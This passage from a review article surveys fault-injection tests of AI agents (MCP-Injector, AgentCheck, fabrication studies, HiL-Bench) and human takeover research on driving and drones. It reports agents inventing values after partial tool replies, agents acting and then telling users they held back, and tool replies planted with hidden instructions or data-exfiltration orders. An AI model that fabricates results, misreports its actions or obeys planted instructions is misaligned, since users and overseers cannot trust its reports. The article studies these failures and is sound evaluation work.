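The models were gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The frameworks were LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and a loop that makes a new plan in each round. Each task ran without MCP-Injector, with MCP-Injector passing replies through unchanged, and with MCP-Injector introducing faults. The second condition tests whether inserting the program itself harms performance.

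Faults cut the average task-completion score by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework, so most of the loss came from poor answers rather than crashes or timeouts.

The larger model showed no more fault tolerance than the smaller one. It finished 91.1% of its runs under faults, against 95.6% for the smaller model, though chance could explain that gap. The estimated difference in the share of its score each model kept was almost zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39 percentage points worse for the larger model to 37 points better. The two models also scored about equally without faults, so the larger one had little opportunity to show greater skill on these tasks. LangChain lost somewhat less than the other frameworks. Iannillo and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive, partly because the planning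 loop made more tool calls and so encountered more faults.

These results come from two models in one family, tested under a harsh fault profile. Permanent error messages make up about two-thirds of the profile, and once MCP-Injector selects a permanent fault, it applies that fault to every later tool call in the run. Many runs therefore had no working tools at all. Without tools, no model could do a task such as finding nearby places on a live map, and the best available response was to say so. One agent did this, offered to try another approach, and scored zero. The fall to 3.23 therefore measures how much function the agents lost, but not how gracefully they handled the loss.

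*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) used milder faults than MCP-Injector and found much smaller effects. Its 1,280 runs covered scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. In tests of one fault type at a time, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts and in 75 of 80 with limits on how often they could call a service. Many of these faults clear after a retry, which probably explains most of the difference from MCP-Injector's results, so the same agent could do well in one test and badly in the other.

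Gupta also compared ReAct, a simple agent that alternates reasoning and actions, with Reflexion, which adds a written critique of its own failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Self-criticism may distract an agent that only needs to try again, but with so few faults the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Confident use of wrong data

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compares faults that give an agent something to react to, such as error messages, with tool replies that look normal but are wrong. The paper's system, also called AgentCheck, records an agent's run with working tools, then replays it with one reply changed.

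The test has 12 fault types in three groups, with ten scenarios each. The tool-execution group covers timeouts, server errors, denied permissions and renamed data fields. The data-quality group covers stale, contradictory, irrelevant and empty replies. To pass a stale-data scenario, the agent must warn that the figure may be out of date. In the security group, a reply or tool description contains hidden instructions, a planted falsehood or an order to send private data elsewhere.

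| Agent | Tool execution, out of 40 | Data quality, out of 40 | Security, out of 40 | Total, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct tool calls | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every agent did worst on data quality. In one scenario, the agents had to find India's current population, and the altered reply gave the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as current. The other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

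Silent failures matter more than crashes because nothing prompts anyone to correct them. If an agent that pays invoices crashes, the manager sees that the job is unfinished. If it reads a stale price list and pays the wrong amounts, the manager gets a normal-looking report, and other software may use its totals. The usual repair, retrying failed calls, doesn't fix silent failures because a retry needs an error to trigger it. When Mazumder and Lia added retries to a Llama agent's software, its passes on timeouts rose from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10, but its passes on stale data went from 4 to 3.

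The gain from retrying is partly a result of how the test works. Retrying also fixed every refused permission, probably because AgentCheck alters only one reply and lets the next one through. In practice, retrying seldom fixes a refused permission. The Llama agent passed 72 scenarios in the baseline for this experiment, compared with 77 in the main test, so differences of a few points mean little. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and advise treating the findings as a hypothesis.

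### Fabrication after a tool fails

A study from November 2026 supports that hypothesis with a different method. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents real files, databases and a local web server, and then injected nine types of fault:

- timeouts, network errors and locked databases, each of which cleared on half of retries;
- refused permissions, missing logins, missing items and failed commands, which never cleared;
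- malformed replies and partial replies, which stayed degraded however often the agent asked.

Each of the 30 tasks had a known answer and another route to it. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified each run by comparing its final answer with the known one. A run was "correct" if the agent reached the right result by any valid route, "fabricated" if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and an "honest failure" if it reported the data as unavailable or gave no result. The table covers 2,100 runs.

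| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered about equally often, but about half of Haiku's failures were fabrications, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek's. A test that counted only correct answers would not have shown this difference.

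The type of fault mattered more than the model. Partial replies led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, while refused permissions led to fabrication in 15.3% and honest failure in 78.1%. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that kept retrying a failed call were less likely to invent answers. With lasting faults that produced a visible error, agents that repeated the call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. When the reply was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. They accepted the bad data at first contact, which the researchers call silent ingestion. To test whether such replies lead to fabrication, the researchers changed only the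 content of the reply, keeping the tool and the timing of the fault fixed. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty reply and 16.0% with an explicit refusal.

"Fabrication" is a strong word for some of these cases, because an agent that correctly adds up the rows it received has invented nothing and may have had little reason to suspect that any were missing. The person who reads the total is still misled. The 38.3% figure may also understate the danger, because the partial-reply fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired.

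### Checking and recovering automatically

Kaynar and colleagues tried to reduce fabrication with a second, stronger model that reviews the agent's work after an error and can suggest a different approach. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks that the answer's main values appear in the tool replies and recalculates simple totals. The second model then checks only whether the answer addresses the right question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

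This raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. It helped least with partial replies, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Recalculating the $32,000 total, for example, finds no error because the total is correct for the rows that the tool returned. The code could check for missing rows if the tool stated how many rows a complete reply should contain.

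Telling the agent never to invent values also reduced overall fabrication to 13.7%, but did not reduce it after partial replies. Removing the agent's written reasoning raised fabrication to 25.6%, which suggests that reasoning gives the agent a chance to catch a suspicious reply before using it.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, went further and automated the choice of repair. Their software classifies each failure and picks a matching response. It retries after a timeout, rewrites a malformed request, fetches fresh data when a reply is stale, and consults another source when two replies conflict. A budget limits the number of attempts, and what happens when it runs out comes close to an explicit rule for graceful degradation. The software returns a partial answer with a notice of what is missing,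 if that is safe, and otherwise stops or refers the task to a person.

In 100 simulated tasks at various fault rates, the system succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for software that only retried. With a single recovery attempt allowed, the success rates were 94.0% and 85.3%, so matching the repair to the fault helped most when attempts were limited. In a separate test with wrong but plausible replies, the system returned wrong answers without warning in 17.6% of runs when its final check was off, and in none when it was on.

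That last result is less impressive than it sounds because the check used the benchmark's own criteria for a correct answer, which an agent in service wouldn't have. Kaynar and colleagues' code, which had no answer key, caught few of the errors caused by partial data. Most of Suresh Babu and Agrawal's experiments also simulated the language model. In a small test with a real model, all three recovery methods completed every task, so the test didn't show which was best. Suresh Babu and Agrawal advise more caution with purchases and other irreversible actions, where an automatic retry could cause the double payment described earlier.

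### Asking for help at the right time

When no automatic repair is safe, the agent should ask a person. It can fail to ask when it needs to, or ask when it doesn't need to. A test that counts only one of these errors is easy to pass. For example, an agent that asks about everything will pass a test that counts only missed questions.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured both in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and planted three to five gaps in each, such as a missing value, an ambiguous term or two conflicting instructions. For instance, a question about "quick pit stops" didn't define "quick". Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, and the colleague supplied the missing fact only if the question addressed a planted gap.

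Recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant. Trinh and colleagues combine them in one score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80%, but a precision of only 8% and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. The table gives the results for the database tasks. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

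| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps missed | Needless questions | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 86.0% | 44.7% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 77.3% | 45.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 40.8% | 64.4% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 38.8% | 45.7% | 57.5% |

No model passed more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask for missing information. The GPT models rarely recognised that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

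Part of the collapse comes from the scoring, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. If it resolves each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, it resolves all four in about 14% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is about 36%, close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. Ask-F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, although a needless question might waste a minute while a missed one might send £480 to the wrong supplier. It is safer to report the two error rates separately and set a limit for each.

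Liu and colleagues tested whether agents can choose correctly between acting and holding back. They built 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, for example because a critical tool has failed. An agent earns credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always asks scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the "act" versions correctly but only 59.1% of the versions that required holding back. In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures to hold back came after a tool reply had revealed it.

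These experiments used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The skill seems trainable. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, and its questions and pass rate improved. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa.

Real people are less helpful than the simulated colleague. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested agents on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and recorded 79 sessions with 19 people. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, people failed 43% of the time to mention the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for a simulated user. The agents also asked poorly targeted questions, which uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32% to 41% of those that made no difference. A full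 test of how agents ask for help therefore needs real people, whose attention is limited.

### Grading by another model

Many of these results depend on a second language model as judge, because agents write free text that simple code can't always score. The judge's reliability depends on what it is asked to do. Kaynar and colleagues first had two judge models sort a sample of 216 runs into categories such as "drift" or "retry loop", and the judges agreed on only 67%. When the judges instead compared the final answer with a known one, they agreed on 94%. A judge without a known answer also detects fabrication poorly. In an early version of the checking system, 39 of the judge's 118 rejections were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones.

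Judges can also reward the wrong behaviour. In the MCP-Injector experiment, one agent converted units from memory without calling the conversion tool, and the judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. The problem showed up in a separate score for appropriate tool use, which was 1.2 out of 10.

When an agent changes something, code can inspect the result. *ReliabilityBench* checks whether the right flight is booked for the right passenger, regardless of what the agent writes about it. This check doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. Liu and colleagues combine code that looks for forbidden actions with a judge that reads the final message. In 115 runs, the agent acted and then told the user that it had held back. The combined method caught 98 of these, which the judge alone would have passed. For the invoice agent, a tester could likewise count payments in the ledger and use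 a judge only to decide whether the report states what is missing.

### How realistic the faults are

Iannillo and colleagues based their fault mix on real reports, but people are more likely to report a tool that stays broken than one that recovers after a few seconds. Transient faults make up less than 1% of the profile, which is why the researchers call it a stress test. Gupta set fault rates by hand. Neither mix shows how often tools fail in service or for how long.

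The content of a fault can be artificial too. For its "incorrect output" fault, MCP-Injector replaces about a third of the words in a reply with random values. Real stale data is internally consistent and harder to spot, like the old census figure. Kaynar and colleagues make some faults more realistic by using genuine operating system errors, but their web server is a local stand-in. AgentCheck injects one fault at a time, whereas a real outage can disable several tools at once.

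How often each fault occurs can change which repair matters most. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, partial replies led to fabrication two and a half times as often as refused permissions did. But if refused permissions were ten times as common as partial replies in a company's own systems, they would cause about four times as many fabrications. To learn how common each fault is, the company would have to log its tool failures, including those that resolve on their own before anyone reports them.

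## Experiments with human operators and models of them

When a software agent or a driverless van can't handle a case safely, it usually passes the case to a person. That person therefore gets only a few cases, which are unusually difficult and often arrive at short notice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation also leaves people badly prepared for this work.

### The ironies of automation

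Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer didn't know how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct. They also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control. Operators also need time to learn what the process is currently doing, and someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process.

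Bainbridge also cited research in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

She wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can correct it. This is a good objection to graceful degradation when the system gets worse quietly. It doesn't apply to a delivery robot that slows to a crawl and reports to its supervisor which sensor has failed, because that robot degrades gracefully while making the fault obvious.

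Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and reported no new experiment. Others can test its predictions that people who have not been controlling a system will take over slowly or clumsily, that practice will help, and that more automation will make failures harder to handle.

### A standard takeover experiment

Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical procedure at Delft University of Technology:

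1. The simulated car drives itself while the participant does a memory task.
2. At a random moment 30 to 60 seconds later, the car issues a transition demand. At its current speed, it is then 7 seconds from a collision ahead.
3. The participant drops the task, takes control and steadies the car.
4. The car resumes automated driving and the sequence starts again, for nine takeovers in all.

Other experiments vary the task and the warning. In *Highly automated driving*, participants read a text on a side screen, then had 8 seconds to respond to a visual alert and a spoken prompt.

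The main measure is takeover time, which runs from the demand to take over until the driver's first action. Researchers disagree about what counts as an action. Many use a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel or a 10% press of the brake pedal. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, used the press of a button on the steering wheel, which a person could do by reflex before looking at the road.

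Driving quality needs separate measures, such as the minimum time to collision, which is the lowest value of the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car 40 metres from a stationary lorry and approaching at 20 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Other measures include peak braking and sideways acceleration, lane position, crashes, and how stressed the driver felt. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found 38 such measures but no accepted standard, so two studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same warning.

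### How long drivers take

The largest meta-analysis here, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 mean takeover times. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study to find out what causes the differences.

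| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer warning instead of a shorter one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 seconds |
| A hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 second |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual warning | −1.41 seconds |

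The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers tend to take longer to take over when they get more warning. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, warnings of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds produced mean takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. With more time, drivers may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. A short mean takeover time after a short warning therefore reflects how fast people can act under pressure, not how much time they need.

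That helps explain why researchers recommend such different warning times, from 5 to 15 seconds in the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate. (Regulators also set minimum periods.) *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* used 5 seconds because earlier work had found it sufficient. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that even 7 seconds leaves drivers poorly aware of the situation. A very long warning has a drawback too, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

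Liang and colleagues propose replacing the fixed warning with a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. A car could then give more time to a driver who is holding a phone, for example. In the experiments they compared, the recommended warnings left an average buffer of 6 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The approach is promising for roadworks that the car knows about in advance, but it can't help when a radar fails without notice, because the car can't start the warning before the fault.

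The meta-analyses also conflict on how traffic and urgency affect takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that surrounding traffic lengthened takeovers and urgency shortened them. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports the opposite for both. The studies differ in their roads, tasks and definitions, so the wide range of takeover times is better established than the size of any single effect.

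Nearly all these results come from simulators; only five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. In real cars, late warnings can be a bigger problem than drivers' reaction times. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two vehicles demanded a takeover an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before drifting out of their lanes, too late for almost any driver relying on the warning to respond.

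The standard experiment is also a weak test of Bainbridge's argument. Participants at Delft waited at most a minute for each demand to take over and were well practised by the ninth, whereas a car's owner might wait months for one. Drivers take over about one second faster the second time than the first, so laboratory averages probably overstate how quickly owners would respond.

### Slow drivers and hasty ones

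Takeover times are skewed, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow. The slow drivers matter most because a crash occurs when a driver takes longer than the time available.

In an invented example, a car gives 7 seconds' warning and its maker is choosing between two displays. Drivers take over in 2.7 seconds on average with display A, with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, and in 3.0 seconds with display B, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for skewed times, display B is far safer despite its slower average, because only about 1 driver in 14,000 exceeds 7 seconds, compared with about 1 in 100 with display A.

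Small experiments can't measure such rare cases. Gomaa and colleagues tested warnings of 4, 8 and 12 seconds on 37 people, a typical sample for this field. If all 37 people in a trial took over in time, the rule of three would support only the claim that fewer than about 8% of drivers fail. Zhang and colleagues note that published averages leave out people who never responded. They found that groups with longer average times also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so the average carries some information about slow drivers, though none about a driver who has fallen asleep. They caution against using their results to decide how much warning is safe.

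A fast response can also be a bad one. A driver who looks up, sees brake lights and jerks the wheel might have a takeover time of 1 second and hit a car in the next lane. The meta-analysis of 51 studies found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Emergencies produce both fast reactions and harsh manoeuvres, so this doesn't show that reacting quickly causes crashes, but it is a reason not to reward speed alone in a test. A better pass mark would require the driver to respond before the deadline, stay in a safe lane and keep a minimum time to collision.

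### More automation and harder failures

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) tested Bainbridge's third prediction by combining the results of 18 experiments. As automation did more of the work, people performed better in normal operation and had less to do. When the automation failed, they performed worse, and they also understood the situation less well. The harm was most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. On this evidence, a display that highlights a possible obstacle leaves its user better prepared for a failure than a system that decides how to steer around it.

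In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) questioned how far this applies outside the laboratory. Many earlier experiments had used simplified tasks and people without professional training. Jamieson and Skraaning studied licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator and didn't find the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure, since automation that stops with an alarm makes different demands on operators from automation that keeps running and gives bad advice.

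Driving data weakly support the 2014 meta-analysis. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, a typical urgent takeover takes 2.15 seconds at Level 3 or above and 1.62 seconds at Level 2, where the driver is supposed to watch the road. They suggest that longer warnings, less urgent situations and handheld devices may explain some of the difference. Takeover time also doesn't measure how well the driver performs. Testers can therefore reasonably expect the trade-off in ordinary drivers, but they should measure it for each system and its actual users.

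### Trust that matches reliability

A person's trust is well calibrated if they rely on a system where it is reliable and check it or take over where it isn't. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses an imaginary air traffic control assistant to illustrate two ways this can go wrong. The assistant recommends an order for landing aircraft, but the controller can't understand its recommendations in time. The controller may ignore it after several such cases, even when it is right (disuse), or may follow it without understanding it (misuse). The paper offers a way to list such failures during design and suggests training as one remedy, but doesn't test whether the training works.

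Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, found that trust in a system can rise even when the system has not improved. They tested 32 people in a driving simulator. In some trials participants did one assigned task, and in others they chose their own tasks and switched between them, as people do in real cars.

| Median result | Assigned task | Free choice |
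|---|---|---|
| Trust in the automation, out of 100 | 71 | 78 |
| Felt readiness to take over, out of 100 | 62 | 52 |
| Glances at traffic in the last 20 seconds | 1 | 0 |

Participants trusted the automation more when they were free to choose what to do, although they knew they were less ready to take over. The link between absorption in a task and collisions differed between the free-choice and assigned-task trials, but the link between absorption and reaction time did not detectably differ. An experiment that assigns one task and measures only reaction time could therefore miss part of the danger. However, the analysis covered many pairs of measures, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

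Calibration is how well a person's trust matches the system's reliability, so a questionnaire about trust alone doesn't measure it. A better test includes cases where the system is wrong. Suppose a robot makes 100 recommendations, of which 95 are right. A supervisor who accepts all of them makes 95 correct decisions. Another, who accepts 90 of the good recommendations and rejects four of the five bad ones, makes 94. The first supervisor scores higher despite catching none of the errors, so testers should report the acceptance rates for good and bad recommendations separately.

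Simulator practice gives operators experience of failures without making the real system less reliable. Bainbridge advised against making the system itself fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

### Remote operators and several machines

There is far less experimental evidence on remote operators than on drivers in their seats. In the trial of the dependability cage, a remote operator resolved three staged problems, but response times were not reported. Remote work makes Bainbridge's concerns more serious. A plant operator could spend half an hour getting a feel for the process, while a remote operator may receive a call from a vehicle they weren't watching, on a road they have never seen. A proper experiment would therefore call operators at unpredictable times after long quiet periods, degrade the video in some trials, and measure both whether they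 choose the right action and how quickly they respond.

Companies also want each operator to supervise several machines. Roboticists use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can handle. A rough upper limit is the average time between a machine's calls for help, divided by the time each call takes. If each machine calls every 30 minutes and each call takes 2 minutes, the limit is 15 machines.

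That limit is too optimistic because calls can overlap. Suppose a supervisor has only eight such robots. When one calls, the supervisor is already busy nearly half the time, because the other seven create 28 minutes of work an hour. If the supervisor finishes one call before starting the next, about a third of calls wait more than 30 seconds. The delivery robots were required to get an instruction within 30 seconds in 19 trials out of 20, and they would miss that target even if the supervisor made no mistakes. If fog stops all eight at once, the last one waits 14 minutes. Such backlogs have already affected deployed vehicles, so testing one robot with one attentive supervisor isn't enough.

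Supervising several machines also gives a person more chances to make small mistakes. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2023) describes pilots who each supervised several small drones. A drone would start only with its throttle lever fully down, but it would drop if the pilot had to take control later with the lever still there. The pilot therefore had to move each lever to the middle during take-off, and with several drones taking off, it was easy to leave one slightly out of place.

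### Feeding unexpected actions to drones

That mistake contributed to a real incident in 2023. A drone crossed its geofence, a virtual boundary, and nobody had set how it should respond. It flew off course and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The pilot had left the throttle slightly too high, lost track of the drone's height and reacted late. Chambers and colleagues considered it short-sighted to blame the pilot without looking for weaknesses in the design.

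They adapted fuzz testing, in which a program feeds software large numbers of unexpected inputs to find out what breaks. In HIFuzz, the inputs are human actions, such as moving the throttle, changing the flight mode or cutting the motors at the wrong moment. Testing has three levels:

1. Software stands in for the pilot and flies a simulated drone.
2. A person with a real radio controller flies the simulated drone, and an app tells them when to make each mistake.
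3. After a safety review and repairs, a person repeats selected tests with a real drone.

There were almost 9 million possible combinations of actions, settings and flight conditions. The team narrowed these to about 160,000 by concentrating on two past incidents, and ran roughly 700 of them. They grouped similar results, then chose 31 varied and mostly abnormal tests for a person to repeat. Of these, 16 were problematic, 13 were acceptable, and two couldn't run properly. In one test, the pilot switched to a mode that keeps the drone level but doesn't hold its position. The drone kept its momentum, rose to 377 metres and travelled more than 550 metres away.

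The tests exposed five design problems. For example, two flight modes that require very different skills were one click apart on the same switch, and the autopilot sometimes kept sending commands after an emergency function had taken over. The team has so far fixed only one of the five, a problem with the throttle. Drones can now take off with the throttle lever in the middle, so pilots no longer have to move it. This change passed a field test, but the team has not yet repeated the related fuzz tests.

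A real pilot accidentally moved the direction stick, which no test had called for, and the drone deviated in a new way. Tests with the software stand-in had missed this because a stand-in makes only the mistakes its programmers have listed.

The team deliberately chose strange cases, so the 16 problematic results out of 31 are not a failure rate. Two researchers ran the human tests on their own team's system, and the app told the pilot what to do. HIFuzz therefore tests whether a drone can tolerate a given mistake, but not how often pilots make it or whether they recover well. A complete test would also let pilots respond freely to an unexpected problem, which Chambers and colleagues plan to do.

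### Proofs that include a pilot

A mathematical description of the operator can also stand in for a person. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) studied an air taxi with a human pilot and a software copilot. The aircraft makes three estimates of its position, one each from satellite navigation, lidar and motion sensors. Tall buildings can disrupt the satellite signal, so the copilot compares the estimates and calls a sensor unreliable if its estimate disagrees with both of the others. It then alerts the pilot and may switch sensors only if the pilot agrees.

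The team wrote down what each part of the system must do and used software to prove properties of the whole. One of these properties is that the active sensor doesn't change if the pilot disagrees with an alert. They then translated the copilot's program into another formal language and checked that it met its own requirements.

This work found nine errors: five in the copilot's design, two in the translation, and one each in the requirements for the copilot and the pilot. Because of one error, the copilot could recommend a new sensor without checking that the sensor was reliable. This error might easily not have appeared in a few simulated flights.

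The proof about the team assumes that the copilot and the pilot each meet their requirements, and derives the team's properties from that. The pilot's requirements include answering every alert about an unreliable sensor in the next time step. One of the proved properties, that the pilot responds to such alerts, largely restates this assumption. A real pilot may be late or overloaded, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave those cases to future work.

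The assumption also doesn't require the pilot to be right. If the pilot wrongly rejects a warning, the aircraft continues to navigate by a bad sensor, and this still counts as correct behaviour in the proof. If the pilot doesn't answer at all, the rules as written have the same result, because the copilot can't switch without agreement. Proofs like this are good for finding contradictions and missing steps in how a person and a machine share a task. To learn anything about graceful degradation, engineers would also need to model pilots who answer late, wrongly or not at all, and then check which properties still hold.

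### What operator models leave out

Some parts of human behaviour are fairly easy to model. For example, Fitts's law uses a button's distance and width to predict how long a finger takes to reach it. It can help a designer decide where to put an emergency control, but it can't predict whether a bored operator will notice that the control is needed.

Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, point out that workload, trust, vigilance and boredom are hard to define precisely or measure directly. These four states matter most after months of uneventful supervision. Workload has no accepted formal definition, and too little of it can harm performance as well as too much.

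Safety analysts have traditionally included people in their models only as a safeguard against the machine's failures. Wang and Pinto argue that models should also cover the ways people fail, such as mode confusion, where a person acts as if the machine were in a different mode. For example, a drone pilot may move a switch one click too far and not notice. A model that leaves out mode confusion omits the crashes a pilot could cause this way.

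Models can also be based on narrow data. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) used 41 participants from a university, with an average age of 23 and under four years' driving experience. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time, so the participants' youth may affect average takeover time less than expected. But the sample gives little evidence about someone who has owned an automated car for years and stopped expecting it to fail.

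### Whether people can be a safety fallback

Some argue that people are too unreliable for a safety argument to depend on them. They can cite fading skills, the half-hour limit on sustained attention, and people who look away when the system works well, as the safety driver did before the 2018 Uber crash. Better warnings may shorten the average response time, but some drivers will still be slow to respond. If better training reduced missed takeovers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, a fleet that issued a million transition demands a year would still have 1,000 misses a year. On this view, the machine must be able to reach a safe state without human help, though that help may still be useful.

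The opposing position is that people seem unreliable because designers give them badly designed tasks. The drone pilots' throttle error came from an awkward take-off procedure, and changing the procedure made the step they got wrong unnecessary. Sounds, practice and keeping phones out of drivers' hands each cut average takeover times by a second or more. Bainbridge herself recommended regular manual control or simulator practice. Airlines train crews to share information, confirm that others have understood it, and agree who makes the final decision. Bhattacharyya and colleagues credit this training with making aviation safer. People can also deal with problems that no designer foresaw, so removing them would lose protection that an automatic stop can't replace.

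How much time the person has to respond settles part of the dispute. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown workable if a process can run safely for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response, and she said the plant should not be built if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The takeover experiments support this distinction. Drivers given 7 seconds usually respond, but that is not reliable enough when a missed response means a crash. The first position is stronger for these short deadlines, and if the system also fails silently, the person gets no warning.

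Relying on people is easier to justify when a vehicle has already stopped safely and an operator has minutes to decide what to do next. Even then, the operator needs good information, recent practice and a manageable number of machines to oversee. The nuclear plant results give some reason to think that trained professionals cope better than ordinary drivers, but they are weak evidence because the experiment is disputed.

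It is still unclear whether training and better interfaces help the slowest people or mostly make quick people quicker. The correlation between the average and spread of takeover times suggests that they may help both, but it comes from comparing groups and leaves out people who never responded. A more direct experiment would give ordinary drivers an automated car for several months, train half of them, and then issue each driver one unexpected transition demand on a closed track. It would need about 280 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed takeovers from 5% to 1%. Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined had about 20 participants.

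## Official test requirements for vehicles and military systems

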